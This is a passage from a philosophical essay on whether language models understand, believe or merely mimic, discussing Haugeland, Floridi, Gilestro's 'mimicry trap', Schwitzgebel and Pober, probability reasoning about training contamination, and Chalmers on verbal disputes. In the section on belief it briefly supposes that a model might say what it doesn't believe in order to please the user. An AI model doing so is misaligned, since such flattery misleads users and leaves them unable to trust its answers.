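| Grief | Why anniversaries are often hard | What loss feels like |

Chen and colleagues add that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps the only way to form an accurate inner model of love is to have loved, but the understanding lies in the inner model, so a system that acquired the same inner model in some other way would understand love too. Whether text could supply that inner model is an open question, and there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Anyone who claims that a language model understands grief therefore has to specify whether they mean the psychology of grief or what grief is like, but no theory of consciousness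 is needed to assess whether it understands algebra.

### Computers that "don't give a damn"

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story about humiliation, a reader has to see why humiliation matters, and Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about its own life could see that. He later extended the idea from stories to games and science. A chess player who notices that a rook has moved diagonally protests, because chess is impossible unless the players insist on its rules. Similarly, a scientist whose measurements contradict each other must reject at least one of them. Someone who accepted every contradiction would not really be thinking about the world, because nothing would count for them as a mistake.

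Brian Cantwell Smith built on this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Suppose a hospital record gives an adult's weight as 7 kilograms instead of 70. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, reckoning gives a dose of 70 milligrams instead of 700. A nurse with judgment realises that no adult weighs 7 kilograms and goes to look at the patient, because the dose has to suit the patient, not the record.

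Roman Krzanowski's *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (2025) applies a similar requirement to language models and argues that even a conscious model might understand nothing. Krzanowski imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and has a purpose. Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks a commitment to the truth of what they write, including sensitivity to error and to reasons. But the copier also cannot translate a line or answer a question about it. So although the example shows that consciousness is not enough for understanding, it doesn't show that someone with all the relevant abilities would also need a commitment to truth.

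Krzanowski also observes that disturbing a model's internal numbers can make it write grammatical nonsense, and he takes this as a sign that its fluency never depended on understanding. The same argument would apply to people. Damage to certain areas of the brain causes Wernicke's aphasia, in which patients speak fluently but make little sense, yet nobody infers from this that healthy speakers do not understand what they say.

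The best reply to all three philosophers is that people can understand things they don't care about. A mathematician with severe depression may be indifferent to whether a theorem is true and still see why it is. A chemist may understand how a product poisons people and help the company hide it. Haugeland could answer that the dishonest chemist does care about getting the facts right in private, since a good cover-up depends on them. That seems true, but it reduces caring to noticing and correcting errors, which a system could do without minding whether it succeeds.

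We expect the stronger kind of caring from a responsible inquirer. We want a nurse to check the record even when she is tired and nobody would find out if she didn't, and we would not leave a patient with someone who understood medicine perfectly but didn't care who died. Smith is right that such a person lacks something essential to good judgment. But we would call this fault irresponsibility rather than a failure to understand medicine. Haugeland's original claim is more plausible for stories about shame or love, for much the same reason that experience seems to matter for grief.

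The useful question about models, then, is how they treat errors. The models that found long proofs in 2026 must have abandoned many false starts, which is evidence that they are somewhat sensitive to error. Claude Opus 4.8 showed less of this sensitivity when it pointed out the flaw in an engineering problem but answered anyway.

Luciano Floridi draws a more general conclusion from the difference between people and machines. In 2023 he described AI as agency without intelligence, because engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. If the same is true of language models, their skill is poor evidence of understanding.

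Floridi is right that success doesn't always require intelligence, but how a machine succeeds varies from task to task. A dishwasher works because its makers built a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough. A proof checker also simplifies a model's task, but the model still has to choose the steps. To apply Floridi's thesis to a particular proof, one would need to show how the model could have found that proof without grasping how the ideas were connected, not just call the model an agent without intelligence.

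### Does a model believe what it says?

On Hills's account, a person who understands why ammonia is polar believes that it is polar and that its shape is the reason. If models have no beliefs, then on this account they don't understand why ammonia is polar, however well they explain it.

The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang argue in "Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think" that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they respond correctly to their evidence. If ChatGPT were a thinker, they say, it would not be rational in this sense, so it does not think. If they are right, it presumably has no beliefs either.

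People ignore evidence too, like the gambler who thinks red is due after five blacks, so the argument needs a standard that gamblers meet and models do not. It also depends on what counts as a model's evidence. "Ammonia is polar" is the correct response if that evidence includes what chemistry books report about ammonia, but it goes far beyond evidence that consists only of which words follow which. But physicists also draw conclusions about atoms from the positions of needles on dials. The argument is strongest when a model agrees with contradictory claims in different conversations, since a believer should notice that they cannot both be true.

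Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction. They hold that models must have knowledge, and therefore beliefs, because they answer questions and make suggestions. But "answer" has a weak sense as well as a strong one. LOOK-UP also answered questions about falling objects, and hardly anyone would say that it believed anything. If answering in the strong sense requires belief, a critic can deny that models answer in that sense.

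The philosopher Simon Goldstein (who had no part in the paper about Z) and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They ask whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. They find strong evidence, including the Othello experiments, that models represent the world, but they hold that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker's account, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true.

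Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that only writes text may still act, since we would not deny beliefs to a person who could act only by writing. They also cite experiments with economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had played the player who receives the offer. Programming agents carry out much longer plans, and it is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

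Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to doubt that models have beliefs and desires. An agent's goals come from its user, it usually starts each session without memories, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions. They consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the agent playing chess with you has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Neither reply is easy to test, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

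They are less worried that a model's weights stay fixed after training. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. But a model can change its answer when the user gives it new information. Unless its developers have given it a memory, it forgets the correction when the conversation ends, but people also forget what they have learned.

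Understanding may not require belief. Catherine Elgin holds that a scientist can understand something by accepting a theory, which means being willing to reason and act on it, without believing it is true. Finnur Dellsén argues similarly in "Understanding without Justification or Belief" (2017). Suppose a creationist biologist uses evolutionary theory to predict which bacteria will become resistant to a drug, and is regularly right. On Hills's account, she does not understand why the bacteria become resistant, because she doesn't believe that natural selection is the reason. On a view like Elgin's, she may well understand it. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that, for machines, representations with the right content could take the place of beliefs.

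This would let a model understand chemistry even if it has no beliefs, but instability would still be a problem. If the creationist biologist understands resistance, it is because she relies on the theory whenever she makes a prediction. If a model used an accurate representation of ammonia for one user but ignored it for another, only because the second worded the question differently, it would at best understand polarity unreliably, whether or not we called the representation a belief.

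## When is denying understanding chauvinism, and when is it justified?

Denying understanding is chauvinistic if two cases get different verdicts on the same evidence and there is no relevant difference between them. For example, it would be chauvinistic for a teacher to fail one of two identical chemistry papers because its author is left-handed. Failing the paper because its author had a hidden copy of the answers would be justified, since a student with the answers can write a perfect paper without understanding any chemistry. Similarly, if understanding requires belief, then chemists must meet that requirement as well as models, and applying it only to models would be special pleading.

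Hidden answers are relevant because they make the paper weaker evidence of understanding. A difference can also be relevant because it concerns part of understanding itself, as belief is on Alison Hills's account. Critics who point to a model's silicon chips, its training or its lack of a body have to show that the difference matters in one of these ways.

### A nation with radios

The charge of chauvinism grew out of a dispute about what minds are. In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that pain is a certain kind of brain activity. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain too, although its nervous system is very different from ours. He proposed functionalism instead, which defines a mental state by the role it plays and so allows different materials to support the same state. This makes it hard to deny that a machine understands merely because it is made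 of silicon, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine does understand.

In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Ned Block, who invented Blockhead, called a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to things that have none. A theory that ties the mind to human neurons would be chauvinist if it denied minds to intelligent Martians. Block thought functionalism risked being liberal. He imagined giving everyone in China, about a billion people, a two-way radio and a few simple instructions, such as which button to press when a certain signal arrives. Together they control an artificial body, and for an hour the whole system has the same functional organisation as a human mind. Functionalism seems to imply that this system has a mind. Block doubted that it had any mental states, especially experiences.

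He also argued that it is hard to avoid one fault without committing the other. A theory that describes a mind's outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes creatures without limbs, but one that describes them only as an abstract pattern may include far too much. For example, a rich man could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits followed the same pattern as the states of his own mind, and the theory would then imply that the economy had a mind.

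Our sense that the nation of China has no mind is clearest for experiences such as pain. It is less clear for understanding, because a large organisation might design a bridge that none of its members could design alone, and some people would say the organisation understands the bridge.

Chauvinism, in Block's sense, is a false conclusion, so denying that a model understands chemistry is chauvinism only if the model does understand it. Special pleading is bad reasoning, which can still reach a true conclusion by luck. We can therefore show that a critic is engaging in special pleading without first settling whether the model understands.

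### The charge at its strongest

*The Mimicry Trap* (2026), by the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, makes the fullest case that many critics reason badly. The trap begins when someone is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person reclassifies the evidence as imitation and so keeps the original view.

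Gilestro's most striking example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished neoclassical poetry in 1773. Many white readers did not believe that an African could have written it. Eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement that she had. In the account Gilestro follows, they signed it after an oral examination. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro thinks no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because the problem was his view of Africans and not her work. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in disputes about software.

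The example illustrates prejudice, but it is not evidence that critics of language models are prejudiced. Jefferson knew of no way a person could write such poems without being a poet. Critics of models can explain how a model might answer correctly without understanding, since it may have read the answer during training.

Gilestro also asks us to imagine that a language model had arrived on a probe from another star, with the same answers and inner workings as ours but no record of how it was made. He expects that many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the model we have. He accepts that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much it should count once we have studied the system's behavior and inner workings. This is the strongest form of the charge, because a critic who would credit the alien machine with understanding has to explain why knowing its history should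 change that judgment.

### Seven tests for a sceptic

Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising the trap. The table gives each with a reply about chemistry that would fail it.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | "Nothing could" |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | "It does all that a chemist does, but without real understanding" |
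| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow from what the thing is? | "It is a machine, so it must be imitating" |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | "It got one molecule wrong, so it understands none" |
| Goal-post | Did the standard change after a machine met it? | "Exams never showed anything" |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works and ignore what it does? | "It only used statistics" |
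| Contamination | Does having learned count against it? | "It has read chemistry books" |

Gilestro diagnoses the trap from a single failure on any of the first three. The other four can be reasonable in a single case, and he counts them as symptoms only when a critic applies them wholesale.

He condenses the first three into a challenge he calls the concession test. He asks at what point the sceptic would concede that this is no longer mimicry if models kept improving, both in what they do and in what researchers find inside them, until they matched or exceeded human experts. The sceptic must name a test that someone could run, and passing it must also count in favour of a person or an animal. The sceptic must set this standard before the results come in.

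A careful sceptic can avoid chauvinism by saying what evidence would change her mind. For example, a chemist might promise to credit a model with some understanding of polarity if it predicted the properties of a hundred newly designed molecules about as well as chemists do. She could also require that altering the model's internal representation of a molecule's shape change its answers about charge and solubility in the right way.

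The test of ontological precedence is too strict, however. Most people think that a table of every possible reply would understand nothing, and they base this judgment on what the table is. The judgment is still reasonable because it depends on a description that we could check. If we opened the machine and found no table, we would change our minds. Critics of language models reason badly when they assume such a description without checking it.

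The demand for evidence also fits some objections poorly. John Searle's claim that rules for handling symbols cannot produce meaning is about what meaning requires, so no exam could refute it. Nor could an experiment refute Gilestro's definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments. Both claims need to be defended by argument. Gilestro's case is stronger against arguments whose description of the facts already assumes their conclusion. As he reconstructs it, Luciano Floridi's argument is that intelligence requires processing meanings, that models process only the form of texts, and that they therefore lack intelligence. The second step is the point in dispute, and Gilestro says that he would withdraw the charge if Floridi specified what finding would count against that step.

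Gilestro's charge of chauvinism concerns denials of intelligence, and he allows that someone might accept that models are intelligent while denying that they understand. He also treats doubts about grounding as open questions, and he considers objections from the lack of a body reasonable if they are about meaning instead of ability. People who deny understanding are therefore open to his charge only if they cannot say what understanding involves beyond the abilities a model has shown.

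### Crows, bees and moving goalposts

Animal researchers have had this dispute for much longer. In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for deciding in advance that animals lack humanlike mental abilities, however they behave. Gilestro describes how sceptics attributed the hooked tools of New Caledonian crows to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a special adaptation, before most researchers accepted that the birds reason about causes.

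Good experiments can settle whether an animal is only copying. In one that Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. The demonstrator always moved a ball that was further away. When the observers had their turn, they moved the nearest one. A bee that merely copied would have chosen the same ball, so the experiment gave the charge of imitation a fair chance to succeed. (Gilestro studies insect cognition himself, and declares that interest.)

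De Waal's reasoning does not easily apply to language models. He argued that when related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they have similar motives. A chimpanzee and a person inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor, so a shared cause for shared behaviour is likely. A language model has no such ancestor and resembles us because engineers trained it on our writing. That training could lead it to produce sentences like ours without having whatever makes us produce them.

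In 2013 Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models*, gave the name "anthropofabulation" to a complementary fault, measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought. People who complain that a model uses rules of thumb may be imagining a chemist who derives every answer from quantum mechanics. Real chemists remember typical cases, guess by analogy and look things up, so understanding chemistry cannot require deriving every answer that way.

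The best-known complaint of this sort is that people move the goalposts. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is supposed to have said that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Gilestro lists chess, Go, professional examinations and mathematical olympiads as achievements that people considered signs of intelligence until a machine managed them.

Changing the test for understanding after a machine passes it can be justified. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, someone might have thought that winning at that level required a deep understanding of chess. Deep Blue showed another way to win, using its ability to examine about 200 million positions a second. It was reasonable to conclude that victories are poor evidence of understanding in a machine that can do this, though they remain good evidence in a grandmaster, who can't.

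Dismissing a machine's success is suspicious when nobody can describe how it could have succeeded without understanding. A critic who dismissed GPT-6 Astra's success with unpublished physics calculations should be able to say how it might have got them right without understanding any physics. If the critic says only that physics calculations turn out not to matter, the critic has changed the standard because a machine met it.

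### Sixteen philosophers

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 people in philosophy, from undergraduates to professors, for three years. Each year the researchers interviewed them about AI and asked them for questions that would best distinguish a person's answer from a machine's. A separate group of 11 philosophers with doctorates answered some of these questions, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then used a scale they had designed to rate the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who had written which.

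| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

Opinion in the interviews moved in a different direction. In 2023 one professor called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants accepted such systems as useful assistants. In 2025 they made more principled objections, such as that a machine has no life in which philosophical problems could arise. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the published version of the study as reporting that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around genuine philosophical thinking as they came to recognise the systems' competence. He suggests that they may have been changing their standards defensively. The researchers offer a kinder explanation, that the machines prompted people to think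 harder about what philosophy is, and Weinberg wonders whether both are true.

The ratings contradict some of what participants said in the interviews. Participants said that the systems lacked originality, yet in 2025 they rated the model's answers higher than the philosophers' for both originality (3.8 to 3.6) and depth (4.1 to 3.7). Anyone who calls machine writing unoriginal but finds it more original when the author's name is missing is applying a double standard. Interviews also included the claim that philosophy requires a life with suffering and commitment. The ratings neither support nor undermine that claim, which needs a separate argument, because readers can't tell from an anonymous answer whether its author has such a life.

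The study is weak evidence. It had few participants, many of them students, and some dropped out. Meng and colleagues recruited them through social media and report no test of whether a difference as small as 3.8 to 3.6 could be due to chance. They paid each participant 40 yuan a year, about the price of a lunch, so the 11 philosophers may have put little effort into their answers. We also can't tell from the averages whether the people who denied the model's originality in the interviews gave it high marks for originality. Even a perfect score would only rate the quality of an answer, which is evidence of what its author understands but not proof.

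### Butterflies and chatbots

Someone can argue for treating machines differently without having a low opinion of their abilities. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) grant that AI may match people in overall sophistication. They still argue that we should presume that aliens who build spaceships are conscious, but not presume the same of many robots.

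Their argument about aliens resembles Copernicus's claim that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. If thousands of species had evolved complex goals, language and cooperation, it would be strange luck for ours to be among the very few conscious ones. We should therefore presume that such aliens are conscious unless we find a reason to doubt it.

Mimicry is such a reason. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because birds take it as a sign of poison. Schwitzgebel and Pober describe the general structure as follows:

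- A model, here the monarch, has an outward sign that normally indicates some further feature.
- A receiver, here the bird, treats the sign as an indication of that feature.
- A mimic has a similar sign, and has it because of how the receiver responds to the resemblance.

The viceroy may happen to be poisonous too, but its wings alone are no longer good evidence that it is. A toy that says "hello" is a similar case. When a person says it, the word normally indicates an intention to greet, but the toy says it because its makers knew how a child would hear it.

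Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that pretraining makes a language model a mimic in this sense, because it rewards the model for matching what people wrote, so that other people can use the result. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, this indicates that the person knows it. A model could write the same sentence because people write it. If our texts had been different and the world the same, the model would have answered differently.

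They therefore reject the parity principle that we should judge aliens and robots by the same tests. They accept that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. But we don't know what matters, so we have to rely on outward signs, and how a sign came about affects what we may infer from it. They can accept the Turing-style argument's requirement of a relevant difference and answer that mimicry is one.

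### From consciousness to understanding

The Sacramento example shows that the argument applies to knowledge as well as consciousness, and it applies to understanding in the same way. A good explanation of why ammonia is polar is normally evidence that its author understands the connection between shape and charge. If a model produces the explanation because chemists have written many like it, it is weaker evidence that the model understands that connection.

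But a student who has only read about ammonia is in a similar position to a language model. If every textbook had said that the molecule was flat, the student would have said so too. Neither has checked the fact, but both may still be able to work out what follows from it. We can test this by asking about a molecule that the books leave out.

New results also make mimicry a weaker explanation. Imitation of human proofs may explain the style of a model's proof, but it does not explain why the proof is valid, because nobody had written a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for the model to copy. Schwitzgebel and Pober themselves say that models stop being pure mimics when later training rewards correct answers or success at a task, although they think the core of what models do still rests on imitation.

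A mimic can also acquire the trait it imitates. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias compares this to convergent evolution, in which different species evolve the same ability independently. A butterfly that evolved to mimic a monarch's poison, and not just its wings, would be poisonous, even if its poison had a different chemical structure. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one.

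How far a system can get by imitation alone depends on who is judging. A toy that says one word can satisfy a child. A chemist who can ask anything about any molecule is much harder to satisfy, and a model that kept satisfying her might need to understand chemistry. There is no comparable test for consciousness, because nobody agrees on what a conscious system could do that an unconscious one could not. The mimicry argument is therefore a lasting obstacle to inferring consciousness from behaviour, but for understanding it is mainly a reason to choose better questions.

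### A model that has read the mark scheme

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem, in their 2023 essay "What Has Feelings?" A crab nursing a wound is some evidence that it feels pain, because it can't have learned to do this from a list of what scientists count as signs of pain. A language model has been trained on such lists and on countless human descriptions of pain, so it can produce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch concluded that scientists should first learn more about feeling in animals, to find deeper signs of it than what a system writes.

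A model's training text also includes textbooks, mark schemes and advice on how to explain things well. The signs of understanding that are easiest to describe in writing, such as a clear definition followed by an example, are therefore the easiest for it to produce without understanding. In the tests on haiku and rhyme schemes, models that defined a concept correctly often failed to use it. Predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run is much harder to fake, even for a model trained on text explaining that people will judge it this way.

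Students can game tests too, by learning from past papers which phrases earn marks. Teachers respond by changing the questions, and people don't consider this prejudice against students.

### Is the comparison with people fictitious?

Other people also have brains and upbringings like ours, which is evidence about their minds beyond anything they say. Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, compares judging intelligence to judging fruit. In an ordinary shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation apples, and that some might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin's standard does not depend on what a thinker is made of. He would trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien more than a computer's, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

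Likeness to ourselves is a good reason to believe that other people have minds, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular student understands chemistry, because students who don't understand it have the same kind of brain. Likeness does help a teacher judge how much a student could plausibly have memorised. A student who answers forty unexpected questions correctly has almost certainly not memorised all forty answers, because people can't remember that much. A teacher can't assume that a model's memory is limited in the same way.

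*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature* to the comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, goes further and calls the symmetry between minds and models "fictitious". We formed the concept of intelligence by studying human beings, and we do not fully know how their minds work. Engineers built language models on a known principle, the statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what models do, so we need not add understanding to the explanation. Establishing general intelligence in a machine would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

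No machine can meet this condition, because its mechanism will account for whatever it does, just as the firing of neurons accounts for what a chemist says. Gilestro calls it "transparency bias" when people think less of a system because they can see how it works.

Vannacci is right that we should use what we know about how a system came about. But he also says that no alternative explanation is available for intelligent behaviour in people, when there often is one for a particular subject. For example, a student may have memorised the answers, and teachers take that possibility seriously.

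### What is a right answer worth?

The same rule of probability can lead to different conclusions about a person and a model. Suppose we apply the invented figures from the mechanics exam to a question about polarity. With understanding, the student and the model each have a 90 percent chance of answering correctly. Without it, the student's chance is 5 percent and the model's is 60 percent. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds of understanding by 18 for the student and by 1.5 for the model. If we began with even odds, we should now be about 95 percent sure that the student understands and 60 percent sure that the model does. The conclusions differ only because the model is more likely to succeed without understanding, so this is not a double standard. We would reason the same way about a student who had seen a leaked copy of the exam.

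A new problem can bring the model's 60 percent down to 5 and restore the factor of 18, but often we can't be certain that a problem is new. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the training text included something similar. The chance of success without understanding is then

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

and a right answer multiplies the odds by about 5.6. The table shows how quickly this doubt reduces the value of an answer, starting from even odds.

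| Chance that the model saw something similar | Chance of success without understanding | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.6 | 90% |
| 20% | 16% | 5.6 | 85% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

Even a 10 percent chance that the model has seen the problem halves the strength of the evidence, so it matters whether a company can show that a result is new. Just making the problem harder may not strengthen the evidence. If a harder problem from the same textbook halves both chances, to 45 and 30 percent, their ratio is still 1.5.

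Asking more questions from that textbook may not help either. If ten right answers were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. But if the model remembers the book, it may get all ten right for the same reason, and together they could raise the odds little more than one would. Two new problems from different parts of chemistry, with no shortcut in common, could multiply the odds by 18 × 18, or 324.

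The formula also shows how denying understanding can be prejudiced. A critic who starts with a probability of zero will end with zero, however many right answers the model gives. A critic who says that understanding makes no observable difference must treat every result as equally likely with or without it, so no result changes the odds. A third critic may respond to each success by raising the estimated chance of success without understanding, just enough to keep the verdict the same, with no new reason for doing so.

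### Telling a prejudice from a reason

A critic who would credit a person with understanding but not a model that gives the same answers should be able to answer four questions:

1. What is the difference between the person and the model?
2. Is it part of what understanding is, or does it make right answers more likely without understanding?
3. Would the critic judge a person in the same way if that person differed from others in this respect?
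4. What result or argument would change the verdict?

The objection "It has probably seen this question before" passes easily. Having seen a question makes a right answer more likely, teachers hold it against students too, and a new question would remove the doubt. The objection "It runs on silicon" fails the second question unless the critic can say what neurons contribute, which Searle's appeal to the causal powers of the brain did not fully explain.

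The objection that a model isn't conscious is harder to judge. If the critic means that understanding includes experience, they must deny that an unconscious being could understand algebra, however well it did algebra. That position is consistent, and calling it a prejudice would be unfair. But the critic should argue for it, and should not present the model's mistakes as the real reason for the verdict.

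People who credit models with understanding too readily can also engage in special pleading, by exempting the model from a standard they apply to people. Few of us would say that a student understood chemistry because she was friendly and articulate, or because she had proved a theorem in number theory. Someone who accepts such evidence from a chatbot has to explain why it should count for more from a chatbot than from a student.

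Excuses for mistakes need the same scrutiny. Early models often said that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. Gilestro attributes this partly to the models receiving text as tokens, which are pieces of words, rather than as single letters. This is a good excuse because we can check it. If it is right, the models should also miscount letters in other words and do better when someone types the letters separately. It does not excuse a mistake about ammonia. Answering every mistake with "people get things wrong too" is a poor defense because that reply would fit any mistake.

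So defenders should also say in advance what would change their minds. Gilestro accepts this when he asks which failures would justify lowering our opinion of a system. In chemistry, the two sides could agree on conditions before a test. The defender might give up the claim that the model understands if it did no better than chance on newly designed molecules, over several attempts and with time to reason. The critic might give up the denial if the model did as well as trained chemists.

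## Is the dispute only about the word "understand"?

Suppose the critic and the defender give the model their test on newly designed molecules, examine its inner workings together, and agree on everything they find. They could still disagree about whether the model understands chemistry. It would then be hard to say what they disagreed about, and perhaps they would only be using the word "understand" differently.

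The philosopher William James gave a famous example of a dispute that leaves nothing to argue about once two meanings of a phrase are distinguished. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

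Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that, if settled, would settle the original dispute. If they can, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. Otherwise it is probably verbal. The result can vary between pairs of people arguing over the same sentence, because some pairs agree on the facts and others don't.

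### Banning the word

Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* describes two views. One is that a system trained only on text cannot understand language, so any test it passes must be a bad test. The other applies the "duck test" to understanding. If something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck, and if something behaves as if it understands, it probably does.

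Suppose a sceptic and a defender with these views are arguing about a model that has just explained why ammonia is polar, and neither may use "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". The sceptic might now say that the model will go wrong on unfamiliar molecules. The defender disagrees, and they can test the model to find out. If it does well and the sceptic gives way, their dispute was about that prediction. If she still thinks something is missing, she has to say what it is without using the banned words.

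| What the sceptic says without the word | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail on new molecules" | Fact | A test on new molecules |
| "Nothing inside it connects shape with charge" | Fact | Changing its representation of shape and checking its answers about charge |
| "Its word 'ammonia' is not about ammonia" | Partly fact, partly a choice between theories of reference | Facts about its training, and then banning "about" as well |
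| "It experiences nothing" | Fact, but with no accepted test | A well-supported theory of consciousness |
| "It has all that a chemist has, but that isn't real understanding" | Choice of concept | Nothing that anyone could discover |

The exercise also shows which of the sceptic's reasons matter to her. If she believes that no system trained on text could ever understand, she would not change her mind even if the model passed every test on molecules. She may sincerely predict that it will fail, but that prediction isn't her reason for denying that it understands.

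For the last row, Chalmers suggests replacing the banned word with two new ones. Understanding₁ is the chemist's abilities plus a suitable inner model, and understanding₂ adds conscious experience. The sceptic and the defender may agree that the model has understanding₁ and lacks understanding₂. If one of them still insists that only understanding₂ is *real* understanding, Chalmers finds it hard to see what could depend on that. They would do better to ask which one is needed for a given purpose. Designing a solvent requires only understanding₁, but a grieving patient may want a listener with understanding₂.

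Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, the two scientists who disagreed about programs that predict falling objects, can also disagree only about a word. Once both have read EQUATION's code and seen all its answers, they have nothing left to find out about it. But before anyone has read the code, their views lead them to look for different things, and one of them may be wrong about what the program will do next.

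The test can fail if a language has only one word for some basic idea, because banning that word would leave people unable to state a real disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare. "Understand" is unlikely to be one, since people can say a lot about explaining, predicting and representing without using it. "Conscious" is a more likely case, which may be why disputes about experience are so hard to restate.

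Researchers can also turn a question about a word, such as "belief", into an experiment. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, inferred from a model's answers and read as its degree of belief, helps predict its answers to new prompts. For example, suppose a model's answers suggest it is 70 percent confident that a drug works. A bet that pays 100 dollars if the drug works would then be worth 70 dollars on average, so if the number describes the model well, the model should recommend the bet at a price of 60 dollars and advise against it at 80. Smolin and Wilder found that such numbers usefully describe highly capable models. A philosopher may still deny that the number is a belief, but would have to accept that it helps predict what the model does.

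### Submarines that swim

Some people think the dispute is only verbal, like William James's example of whether a man circling a tree goes round a squirrel that always keeps the trunk between them. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Russian uses the same verb for the movement of fish and ships, so a Russian speaker may say that submarines swim and an English speaker that they don't, even though both agree about everything a submarine does.

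Turing had some sympathy with the view that the dispute is only about a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his forecast that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But that would be a change in English, and it would not make a machine that only played back recordings any more intelligent.

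*All aboard the Turing Submarine* accepts that whether submarines swim depends on how we define swimming, but objects to the conclusion that we need not ask what the device is really doing. The submarine question is only about a word because we already know what submarines do. Engineers designed the propeller and can say how fast it will drive the boat and what will jam it. Nobody can say nearly as much about a language model, so two people who disagree about whether it understands chemistry usually also disagree about what it will do. They would have to learn much more about the model before their dispute was only about the word "understand".

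### Who understands water?

Scott Alexander's *Meaningful* (2019) is a parable about people who deny understanding to those who know less than they do. Two children read an AI-written story in which boys splash each other until they are sopping wet. One child says the AI understands water. The other replies that it knows only how words are related and has no idea how being wet feels.

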